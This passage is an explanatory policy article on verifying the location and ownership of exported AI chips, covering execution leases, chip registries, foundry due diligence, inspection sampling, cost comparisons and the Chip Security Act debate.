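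*5G CATS* shows how quickly those errors add up. If a time limit accepted 99.9% of honest replies and a single failure disabled a chip for good, an honest chip would have about a 63% chance of being disabled over 1,000 checks. In the paper's simulated timings, this rule disabled 11 of 20 honest chips.

They instead propose temporary permissions called execution leases. Each successful check lets the chip run for a limited time. If a check fails, the chip stops when its lease expires and starts again after the next successful check. The verifier also flags any chip that fails at least nine of its last 1,000 checks. Applied to the same timings, these rules stopped no honest chip for longer than one round. They flagged none of the 20 honest chips and all 20 chips whose replies came through a 100 km relay.

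Leases would still need a carefully chosen length. If each lease lasted for only one check, about one of Northlight's 1,000 chips would be stopped at any given time, and that chip could hold up the others if they were all training one model. A lease long enough to cover three checks would almost eliminate this problem if failures are independent, but it would also let a diverted chip run longer before stopping.

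### Chips that answer correctly, and chips that cannot answer

As with Northlight, a correct location does not show who benefits from a chip. The unsigned design note acknowledges that its system does not cover cloud chips in permitted countries, which would include the B200s that Tencent agreed to rent in Japan.

Location checks also begin too late to catch some smuggling as it happens. As Avellar and Grunewald point out, a chip cannot reply until someone has installed it and connected it to a network, so the checks would miss a diversion on the way to a data centre. A chip diverted to China might never contact a landmark.

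BIS could treat a chip's failure to report as a warning sign, as Burga suggests, but it would need to know which chips should be reporting and when they should have started. Chips can also fail to report for innocent reasons, such as repairs or storage. In the Super Micro case, the missing servers were supposedly in a warehouse, which would have explained why none were reporting.

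## Tracking chips from factory to data centre: registries, paperwork and inspections

BIS can follow up on a silent chip only if it knows that the chip exists and where it is supposed to be. In 2023 CNAS said that BIS had no reliable way of knowing where exported chips were supposed to be, and called this a primary problem for enforcement. Solving it requires a record of each chip's provenance.

### From foundry to scrapyard

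A complete record would start when a foundry makes the silicon and end when somebody destroys the chip. Companies already keep parts of this record for their own purposes, but nobody combines the parts.

| Link | What the record should hold | Where the chain breaks now |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Designer, manufacturing process, transistor count and number of dies (the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) | The foundry relies on the designer to say what the chip is for |
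| Packaging company | Which dies and memory went into each finished chip, and its serial number | A designer can have dies packaged out of the foundry's sight |
| Server builder | Which chips are in each server, and who bought it | The buyer may not be the end user |
| Distributor and reseller | Every buyer and delivery address | The distributor may not know its reseller's customers |
| Customer | Owner, site and date of installation | Most customers have no duty to keep an inventory for BIS |
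| Resale | Old owner, new owner and new site | No central register exists to receive the report |
| Scrapping | Who destroyed the chip, with proof | An owner can write off a working chip and sell it |

Exporters generally cannot see whether a customer passes its chips on, as CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* points out. After one unreported sale, the records still list the old owner. Avellar and Grunewald note, however, that data centres BIS has approved in advance as "validated end users" already have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

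### What a registry entry would join together

CNAS proposed a central registry in which owners would report whenever they resold, lost or destroyed a chip. Because printed serial numbers are easy to copy, each entry should also hold the public half of the chip's identity key, so that an inspector could ask the chip itself to prove which entry it belongs to. An entry for one of Northlight's chips might look like this:

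| Field | Entry | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number and public key | Unique to this chip | Nvidia, and the chip by signing a message |
| History | Nvidia, server builder, reseller, Northlight | Each company for its own part |
| Owner | Northlight Compute | Portugal's company register |
| Beneficial owner | The Portuguese director | Only the director and the Shenzhen company |
| Declared site | Data hall in Lisbon | An inspector or a location check |
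| Status | In use | An inspector |

The entry for the beneficial owner is false, and nothing else in the table would expose it. The registry would still be useful if somebody discovered the director's private agreement later, because BIS could immediately list every chip Northlight had bought and every other company registered under the same name. BIS could also use it to catch some simpler lies. For example, if two companies declared a chip with the same key, at least one of them would be wrong.

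### Huawei's order at the foundry

A buyer managed to hide even at the start of the supply chain, which should be the easiest part to watch because so few companies are involved. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and that only three companies produce high-bandwidth memory.

Huawei has been under a strict US export ban since 2020. According to a letter from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), the Chinese design company Sophgo ordered roughly $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC as if for its own products and diverted them to Huawei. The letter calls Sophgo a front company and says Huawei obtained millions of controlled dies in 2023 and 2024. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei.

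The evidence came from the end of the supply chain, when TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart, found a TSMC-made die inside Huawei's Ascend AI processors in October 2024. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) says that other critical components of one Ascend model came from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. TSMC now faces a possible $1 billion penalty, but this would not recover the dies already in China.

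BIS responded in January 2025 with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why the existing red flag, which covered chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, was not enough. Some chips with fewer transistors still exceed the performance limit. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company build it into a more powerful package. Contracts may forbid the foundry to study the design file, and the file would not necessarily show how fast the finished chip would be.

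The new rule reversed the usual default of trusting the customer. A foundry or packaging company must presume that any logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre process or a more advanced one is a controlled AI chip. It can overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

- A designer that BIS has approved or authorised vouches for the chip's performance.
- The foundry packages the chip itself and confirms that it is under the transistor limit.
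- A packaging company that BIS has approved confirms the same thing.

CSIS puts that limit at around 30 to 40 billion transistors, depending on the year and whether the package contains high-bandwidth memory. To count as authorised, a designer had to be headquartered in Taiwan or a close US ally, have no Chinese parent, and let the foundry pass its customer information to BIS. Since 13 April 2026 it has also had to apply for full approval, and its authorised status expires 180 days after it applies.

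This design is strong because the foundry can check the important facts itself. It knows which process it used and can confirm the transistor count with the packaging company, so a forged document is little help to a front company. CSIS, whose analysis was co-written by a former TSMC lawyer, thinks the rule greatly reduces the risk that designers will misdescribe their chips. The rule also covers many ordinary chips unrelated to AI, whose makers need the same attestations. The foundry still has to find out who owns the designer.

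In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that the rule did not itself require anyone to get a licence. It told foundries which chips to presume were controlled, but the worldwide licence requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS stopped enforcing in May 2025. In June 2026, two other senators warned that subsidiaries of Chinese companies could exploit this gap by ordering custom chips, the Miami Herald reported. The head of BIS testified that supplying a Chinese front company would still break the law, and the House committee's chairman wrote that, to the committee's knowledge, foundries had kept following the rule. Neither letter identifies a chip that got through because of the gap.

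The November 2026 rule kept the presumption and made it harder to overcome. According to Morrison Foerster, designers without approval or authorisation now have fewer options, depending on where they or their ultimate parents are based. But the same rule formally removed the worldwide licence requirement, so a front company designing chips in a country with no licence requirement still seems to have a good chance if it can hide its parent.

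### Comparing documents that different people wrote

Once a server leaves the builder, an auditor can try to trace it through its paperwork. Avellar and Grunewald suggest picking a random sample of chips and comparing their licences, purchase orders, invoices and end-use statements with one another, then with the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill and the warehouse's record of what arrived. If the reseller's invoice and the airline's waybill both list 125 servers for Northlight but the warehouse logged only 65, the auditor needs an explanation for the other 60.

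Document checks are strongest when the documents come from parties with no shared interest. A buyer can forge its own lease and inventory, but it would need help to alter an airline's records. Avellar and Grunewald still rate the effectiveness of these checks as low, because a moderately well-resourced smuggler can defeat them. They would use them mainly for direct sales by American companies and their subsidiaries, since foreign resellers may not hand over their records.

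Hidden trackers let officials follow a shipment without relying on paperwork. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had secretly placed them in some shipments of AI servers that they considered at high risk of diversion. Trackers work while a chip is in a box and cannot answer a landmark server. But they suit investigations better than routine checks, because officials must already suspect the shipment. They also follow the box or server they are attached to rather than the chip itself, and resellers in China told Reuters that they search for trackers.

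### Looking at the machines

An on-site inspection should begin with paperwork, sent before the inspectors travel. In Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, the company sends its licence, a list of serial numbers, a rack map and the names of the people who will show the inspectors round. On site, the inspectors choose machines at random, compare their serial numbers with the list, check the labels for tampering and test whether the equipment works.

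The names matter because one of the defendants in the Super Micro case is accused of posing as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection. Even a poor list helps, because an inspector who knows only that a company bought about 10,000 chips can still notice that its building has room for 1,000.

Video checks cost less than on-site inspections but are easier to fake. One version uses fixed cameras, each with its own cryptographic certificate and positioned so that another camera would record anyone tampering with it. In a cheaper version, an employee carries a camera through the building while the auditor gives unpredictable instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. These instructions make it harder to substitute a recording, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that AI can now generate false video in real time. They suggest adding laser scanners,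 which nuclear inspectors use to detect movement around guarded items. They rate both kinds of video check as moderately effective and on-site inspection as highly effective.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors do not need to examine every chip. If a share *f* of the chips is missing and an inspector asks to see *n* of them at random, the chance of discovering at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

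If 1% of the chips are missing, an inspector needs to check 300 at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one gone, but if 10% are missing, 29 checks are enough. If Northlight sold 60 of its 125 servers, 48% of its chips would be gone, and an inspector who asked to see five chosen at random would have a 96% chance of noticing.

An inspector must sample chips from the whole population being judged. Suppose a company has ten halls with 1,000 chips in each, and has emptied one of them. Twenty-nine checks spread at random across all ten halls would have a 95% chance of finding a missing chip, but 29 checks in one randomly chosen hall would have only a 10% chance. Smuggling seems to be concentrated in a few large cases, so a regulator that visits only a few convenient sites could easily miss it.

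CNAS used the same formula to design a worldwide programme. BIS would need 229 checks to be 90% confident of noticing if 10,000 chips had gone missing from a stock of one million, or about 460 checks a year to reach that confidence every six months. A larger stock would require more checks, because 10,000 chips would be a smaller share of it. Koopmanschap and Barten put the world total at 20.2 million AI chips. If half of those are outside the United States, the programme would need about 4,650 checks a year. BIS made about 1,000 end-use checks in 2021 for all the goods it controls, although one visit to a data centre could cover many chips.

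All of these figures depend on the inspector recognising a missing chip. If convincing replicas fill some of the gaps, only the remaining gaps count towards *f*. If 10% of the chips are gone and such replicas have replaced 95% of those, the share that an inspector could notice falls to 0.5%, and 29 checks would find a gap only about 13% of the time. If convincing replicas fill every gap, no number of checks will reveal the loss.

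Attestation of a powered-on chip fixes this if the inspector connects directly to the machine and checks the signature against the public key in the registry. A replica cannot produce a valid signature, and a different genuine chip with a copied label would sign with the wrong key. Inspectors would then count both as missing, which restores the original odds. Avellar and Grunewald suggest reading serial numbers first and using this slower test as confirmation. Choosing the chips for this test at random, whether or not their labels look right, would be safer against a careful smuggler.

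### Asking for chips back

BIS could use a random return scheme to check chips without sending inspectors to them. It would pick entries from the registry and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to ship that particular chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office, where staff would check it and send it back. A chip that failed to arrive would trigger an investigation.

Returning chips for inspection looks like a small burden for data centres. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of an American supercomputing centre with 1,056 A100 and H100 processors, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year, or roughly five. CNAS's scheme would inspect one chip in every 2,000 each year, so a centre of that size would have to return about one chip every two years. The replacement rate is well below the failure rate of about 5% that CNAS guessed in 2023, so returns would add proportionally more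 work than CNAS expected, but still only about one removal for every nine that happen anyway. The study is less informative about newer systems that mount several processors on one board, where removing a single chip may not be practical.

The deadline is meant to be too short for a chip to come back from China. A passenger could probably carry one from Shenzhen to Lisbon within 48 hours, though, so a 24-hour deadline would be safer. Embassy staff would also need to power the chip up, because a smuggler could return a different chip with the right label.

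A more serious limitation is that CNAS designed its sampling rate to detect large-scale smuggling across the whole stock. If Northlight had sold 480 chips and BIS made one request per 2,000 chips each year, BIS would have only about a 21% chance of asking for at least one of them in a year. BIS would have to send more requests to new or risky buyers, as CNAS suggests.

### What nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq

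Nuclear inspectors have long used a similar combination of records and visits. At each plant, they take the opening stock of nuclear material, add what arrived, subtract what left and compare the result with what is there. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". For Northlight after a secret sale of 60 servers, the calculation would be 1,000 + 0 − 0 − 520 = 480 chips. Chips are easier to account for because a count of them should match exactly, whereas measurement errors in a plant that processes uranium or plutonium can leave a difference even if nobody has taken anything.

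The International Atomic Energy Agency did not detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s, even though the accounts at declared sites balanced. Avellar and Grunewald attribute this partly to the agency's reliance on routine inspections of individual facilities. Afterwards the agency began to consider everything it knew about a country's nuclear capabilities, including evidence from outside the declared sites. A chip regulator would likewise need trade data, satellite images and Chinese procurement records to look for undeclared data centres.

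In certification schemes for sustainable commodities, an auditor attests that every company in the supply chain has met a standard, so goods that pass through an uncertified trader can't be sold as certified. Nvidia could do something similar by supplying only distributors whose resellers report each sale to the registry. Chips are easier to track than palm oil, because each chip keeps its own key, while a trader can mix certified and uncertified oil in one tank. But a certificate would show only that a reseller had followed the procedure, and a reseller can do that and still sell to Northlight.

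### Chips that nobody registered

A registry that began tomorrow would miss the chips already sold. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are attributed to China and the rest belong to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, which would leave perhaps a million unaccounted for. It is much harder to find out where the chips are. Epoch AI has located only 15% of all the chips, though it looked only for large facilities.

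Searching for the rest by satellite would work only for big sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s. In the test they cite, the software missed all four of the smaller sites. Northlight's 1,000 chips would draw about one megawatt, and their cooling equipment would look much like a hospital's or a hotel's.

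It would be more practical to have owners register existing chips themselves. Nvidia could require registration for repairs, software support or new orders, which would give honest customers and anyone who hoped to buy again a reason to register. Companies that had already diverted their chips would not register, but if most honest owners did, there would be fewer chips to search for. The old unregistered chips would also matter less over time. Somala and Bye's figures imply a rate of about six million Nvidia chips a year. At that rate, newly registered chips would outnumber today's entire stock in less than four years, and the old ones would be slower.

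### Who should keep the list

CNAS, like Avellar and Grunewald, would give the registry to BIS, which can compare it with licences and export filings and punish owners who lie. BIS would find it harder to track resales between foreign companies, because a complete record would need cooperation from resellers and governments abroad. Nvidia is better placed than BIS to know which keys are genuine, but it earns money from the customers it would be reporting.

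The data would also need protection, because a full registry would show where most of the world's AI computing power is and who owns it. Competitors, thieves and foreign militaries would want that information. Splitting the data between organisations would reduce the risk. Nvidia could hold the list of keys, BIS could hold the records of owners and sites, and an auditor could see only the entries in the sample it was checking.

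An international agreement would complicate the choice of who keeps the registry. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for verifying or enforcing such agreements, and seven included a chip location registry. China would be unlikely to report its chips to an American enforcement agency, so a registry covering both countries would need a keeper that neither controlled.

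## What verification would cost, who objects and what Congress has proposed

Checking where AI chips are would cost far less than the chips themselves. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that ping-based location verification, in which trusted servers time a chip's signed replies, would cost less than $1 million for firmware development and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The highest annual figure would buy only about 400 chips at the roughly $30,000 each that Chinese universities have paid. But someone would also have to investigate the chips that fail the check, and the chip industry worries that foreign customers will distrust hardware that reports its location.

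### What the estimate leaves out

The annual figure assumes 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each, according to Transformer. That would pay for a fairly coarse location check. In a test mainly in the United States, one location service needed 450 landmarks to place computers within 100 km, so the same precision worldwide would cost much more. Export enforcement often doesn't need that much precision.

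Avellar and Grunewald propose that chip manufacturers write the firmware and set up the servers. Even the top estimate of the cost, $12.5 million, is only about 0.01% of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2025.

The estimate does not include inspectors or staff to follow up suspicious results, work that would mostly fall to BIS. Avellar and Grunewald expect the agency to remain short of resources even if Congress grants the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027. That money would also have to cover licensing and all other controlled goods. A Bloomberg article from April 2026, summarised in CSET's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026), examined how staff shortages and licensing bottlenecks at BIS could slow even the legal exports the administration wants to encourage.

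If ten million chips abroad were subject to location checks and one in 1,000 wrongly failed in a year, BIS would get 10,000 false alarms. That is about ten times the number of end-use checks it made in 2021 for all the goods it controls. Many of the alarms would come from the same few sites, and an email might settle most of them, but six export control officers in East, South and Southeast Asia could not visit the rest.

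Avellar and Grunewald would therefore give much of the work to private auditors accredited by BIS. No accreditation system exists yet, and one would need strict rules about who chooses the auditor. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors accuse one defendant of arranging a "friendly" auditor.

### Two comparisons of the methods

Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that could start within about a year. They judged each against well-resourced buyers linked to a state, businesses that buy through shell companies, and brokers set up to supply barred users. A method rated "high" is hard for any of these adversaries to evade. A sophisticated adversary can get round a "medium" method, and a moderately resourced one can defeat a "low" method alone. They used their own judgement, not a formal model, to assess both costs and effectiveness.

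CSET published a separate comparison of verification methods in October 2026. Jacob Feldgoise, who wrote it with two others, tells Tavenner that they required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some were also not verifiable or accurate enough.

Security was the common problem because people can fake satellite signals cheaply and generate false video with AI, and a data centre's operator can interfere with inventory software on its own machines. CSET also considered "topology-based" methods, which estimate a chip's location from the networks it connects to, but an owner can route traffic through somebody else's network.

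| Method | Avellar and Grunewald | CSET |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Meets all four criteria |
| Ping-based location check | High | Meets all four criteria |
| Sending requested chips to an embassy or other office | High | Falls short on security |
| Video inspection | Medium | Falls short on security |
| Inventory software | Not rated | Falls short on security |
| Satellite or topology-based location | Not rated | Falls short on security |
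| Export documents | Low | Not among the methods reviewed |

The clearest disagreement is about chips that owners send in for inspection. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that a smuggler could move a serial number to another chip or submit a replica, and they propose training embassy staff to spot both. CSET rates these inspections lower, which seems right if staff only read labels, but less so if they also check the chip's signature.

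Avellar and Grunewald's high rating for ping-based checks is also generous. It is supposed to cover even buyers backed by a well-resourced state, which could plausibly take over a landmark or use fast private fibre to make a chip seem closer than it is. The rating is more accurate for brokers and shell companies.

No method for finding out who a buyer is, or what it does with its chips, rated above "medium". Comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business rated "low", because a front company can choose one that needs a lot of computing. The most reliable checks therefore all concern a chip's location, which Northlight can report truthfully.

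### CSET's cost simulation

CSET simulated more than ten million scenarios to compare the two methods that met its criteria, physical inspections and ping-based checks. For each scenario, it modelled the cost of each method and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any scenario.

By a rough calculation, ping-based checks cost much less per chip than physical inspections. A server network that costs $12.5 million a year and covers ten million chips works out at $1.25 per chip per year, and it can repeat the check every day. If a trip to a data centre with 1,000 chips cost $10,000, a single inspection would cost $10 per chip. Inspecting a giant data centre would cost less per chip, but smugglers can use small sites too.

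Running millions of scenarios protects against a wrong guess about one price or detection rate, but it does not correct an assumption that all the scenarios share. How the scenarios treat diverted chips that never answer a ping is particularly important, because looking for those chips also costs money.

Feldgoise says that ping-based checks have serious limitations and that inspections usefully supplement them, especially for following up leads. CSET concludes that the best system would probably combine ping-based checks with a small number of inspections, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest much the same division of work. Feldgoise expects location checks to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but calls the exact amount of smuggling they would deter "unknowable". Neither comparison can therefore show how many fewer chips would reach China per dollar spent.

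### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the sponsors of a House version. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a revised text.

The original bill required chips and computers listed under 3A090 and 4A090 to have "chip security mechanisms" before export. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, these could include export certificates, periodic check-ins with a server and software that authenticates the chip. Avellar and Grunewald quote wording, apparently from this version, that calls for mechanisms "that implement location verification".

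The March 2026 text is broader. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a definition that covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Any mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern. The Commerce Department would decide which mechanisms to require. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points out that on-site audits would suit data centres that keep their machines off the internet.

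The revision also gave the government and industry more time:

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date if enacted in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips need a security mechanism | 180 days | One year | December 2027 |
| Commerce sets up reporting of failures | 180 days | One year | December 2027 |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years | December 2028 |
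| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms | "Shall" | "May", within two years of the assessment | December 2030 |

Rehman, who has no legal training and wants faster action on AI risk, assumes that pressure from the chip industry caused the delays. Nvidia makes about six million AI chips a year, so the first change alone would let about three million more leave the factory before the requirement began. Commerce could act before the deadlines.

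The reporting duty seems to have become stricter. CSIS says that exporters originally had to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. Under the March text, BIS must be notified if a mechanism still cannot confirm, after a reasonable time to check or repair it, that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern. A chip's failure to respond would therefore become reportable.

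Rehman also objects to the word "periodic", because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did with replicas. Random visits would be better, and the quoted wording doesn't forbid them, so Commerce could require them in its own rule. The bill would also allow, but not require, Commerce to record where each exported chip is and who uses it, which would amount to a chip registry.

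### The wording on kill switches

Nvidia has campaigned against what it calls backdoors, kill switches and spyware in its chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" such features. It quotes a clause from before the March revision, which says the bill may not be read as requiring mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

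This clause does less than its supporters say. It prevents Commerce from using the Act to require a kill switch, but manufacturers could still add one voluntarily, and Congress could require one in a later law. It does address the narrower complaint that the bill itself would force Nvidia to build chips that Washington could switch off.

### The Act's place in the defence bill

Congress passes a defence authorisation bill almost every year, so members try to attach other proposals to it. The House passed its version for the 2027 fiscal year by 216 votes to 212 in July 2026 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The House and Senate then had to agree on a common text.

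On 8 December, a senior House Republican released the text of the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which runs to more than 4,000 pages. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. An article on the Swedish news site Techkoll, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), identifies these requirements as the Chip Security Act, one of three chip measures in the bill. The other two would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips and press allied countries to sell China less chip-making equipment.

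The bill was not yet law on 9 December, when the House Rules Committee was due to consider it before final votes in both chambers. Negotiators often change a proposal when they add it to a larger bill, so the final deadlines and definitions may differ from those in March.

The package goes well beyond tracking. Chris McGuire, a National Security Council official under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that it would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. It would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. If McGuire is right, it would address both smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent, though it would still be hard to establish who is renting them.

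Some opponents wanted Congress to leave chip measures out of the defence bill. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argued that this would avoid harming the American AI chip industry. But two of the measures, including the Chip Security Act, had support from both parties, and several committees had spent the preceding weeks investigating Nvidia.

### Would tracking make chips less secure?

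In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (May 2025), the government-relations strategist Joseph Hoefer argued that any tracking system would itself be a target for attack. He warned that people could fake or redirect location signals, and that collecting those signals could reveal the positions of sensitive facilities.

Supporters reply that a ping-based check would use an identity key already in recent Nvidia chips, would not need a backdoor and would not give the verifier access to the data a chip was processing. This answers the objections about the chip itself well. The danger of exposing sensitive sites is harder to dismiss, although Commerce could reduce it by asking only whether each chip was inside its approved area.

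Privacy raises a similar issue. John Villasenor, an engineering and law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, said in Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) that many buyers would "rightly" be uncomfortable with this level of surveillance. Confirming a chip's rough location reveals little new about a company that has already told its supplier which building its servers are in. The objection is stronger for a company that has never given anyone its address, though exporters need to know the destination anyway.

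### Would tracking cost American companies sales?

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, which represent technology companies, wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about the bill's "burdensome" requirements. They wanted a thorough review of technical feasibility and standards before any legislation. Opponents also fear that foreign governments will distrust tracked chips and buy Huawei's instead.

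Few buyers could do so for now, because Huawei's planned 2026 output has only about 1/25 of the total computing power of Nvidia's. The fear would become more realistic if Huawei caught up, so lost trust could do more harm over time even if the servers became no more expensive. A legal requirement would at least apply to all American chipmakers, so none of them could win customers from another by offering untracked chips.

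Nvidia has since weakened the industry's case. On 30 November 2026 it began requiring newer cloud companies outside the United States to run Nvidia's location-tracking software. It acted under intense political pressure, so it may still expect to lose some sales, but it evidently does not expect tracking to drive all of these customers away.

China's complaint in 2025 is the main evidence that distrust is a real problem. Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia about the security of its H20 chip, and Transformer suggests that the proposed tracking law had increased their concern. Nvidia answered that its chips contained no kill switches or backdoors.

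The Chinese government wants companies to use domestic chips, which gave it a reason to discourage purchases. Its suspicion could also have been sincere, since few governments would want hardware in their data centres that a rival could monitor. But the Act is meant to catch chips that reach China illegally. If Chinese customers refused to buy legal chips because of it, American companies would lose money, but the controls would not be weaker.

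### Is it feasible, and would it catch anyone?

Hoefer wrote in 2025 that tracking chips in real time was "simply not feasible at scale". Other critics noted that major changes to a chip's design take two or three years, while the original bill allowed only 180 days. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which focuses on risks from AI, replied that Nvidia's own documents showed the necessary key was already in its processors. IAPS, the institute that published Avellar and Grunewald's report, also found a software-only system feasible and relatively cheap, and estimated that adding the feature could take as little as six months.

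Events have mostly supported the bill's defenders. CAIS Action Fund says Nvidia agrees that it can verify chips' locations in software, and Nvidia has now built and deployed a tool that estimates them. The argument that location tracking is technically impossible is no longer convincing, though a determined smuggler might still defeat the tool.

Hoefer made a better point, that a chip's location does not show whom it serves, and would rather the government improve customer vetting, watch resellers more closely and monitor cloud companies. Those measures address who benefits, but Avellar and Grunewald's ratings suggest that they are easier to evade. Location checks would catch Company-1 sending servers to China, and better vetting might catch Northlight, so there is a good case for doing both.

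Hoefer also predicted that the law would mostly burden honest companies while smugglers found ways around it. The choice of mechanisms in the March text should reduce that burden. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* calls the bill a "measured approach" and cites the $2.5 billion Super Micro case as evidence that existing controls are not enough.

Several participants in this debate have money at stake. Nvidia profits from selling as many chips as it legally can, and the trade associations speak for companies with similar interests. On the other side, GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) urges Congress to pass the bill. GeoComply sells location verification technology and promotes the report to potential customers on its website. Transformer discloses that its publisher receives money from the Future of Life Institute. These interests don't make anyone's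 arguments wrong, but claims about cost and feasibility deserve more trust when they come with a working prototype or published calculations.

### Jensen Huang's two accounts of smuggling

The debate in Congress changed partly because Jensen Huang acknowledged smuggling in his Senate testimony on 3 December 2026. In May 2025 he had denied that there was any evidence of diversion, and Caro recalls that he also said that year that buyers "monitor themselves very carefully".

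Senators of both parties were sceptical of Jensen Huang's explanations. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying repeatedly to justify selling chips to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang said, "I made statements that were truthful" (Bell, 2026, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*), and maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls.

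Huang's statement in May 2025 was about whether evidence of smuggling existed, and CNAS and several news organisations had already published some, though he may not have known about any particular shipment. The claim that buyers monitored themselves looks worse in hindsight, because Company-1 was allegedly sending servers to China in those same weeks.

Huang now attributes the smuggling to the complexity of the supply chain. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes his explanation that it happens "somewhere down the road, from our customers’ customers’ customer". This fairly describes how Nvidia loses track of its chips, but it also supports the tracking law, because a chip that responds to a landmark server can be checked directly, however many companies have bought and sold it since it left the factory.

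Huang also testified that customers often keep the computers in boxes for weeks or months before setting them up. The chips cannot respond to a ping during that time. If Congress passes the Act, Commerce will have to decide how long a newly delivered chip may go without responding before someone has to tell BIS.
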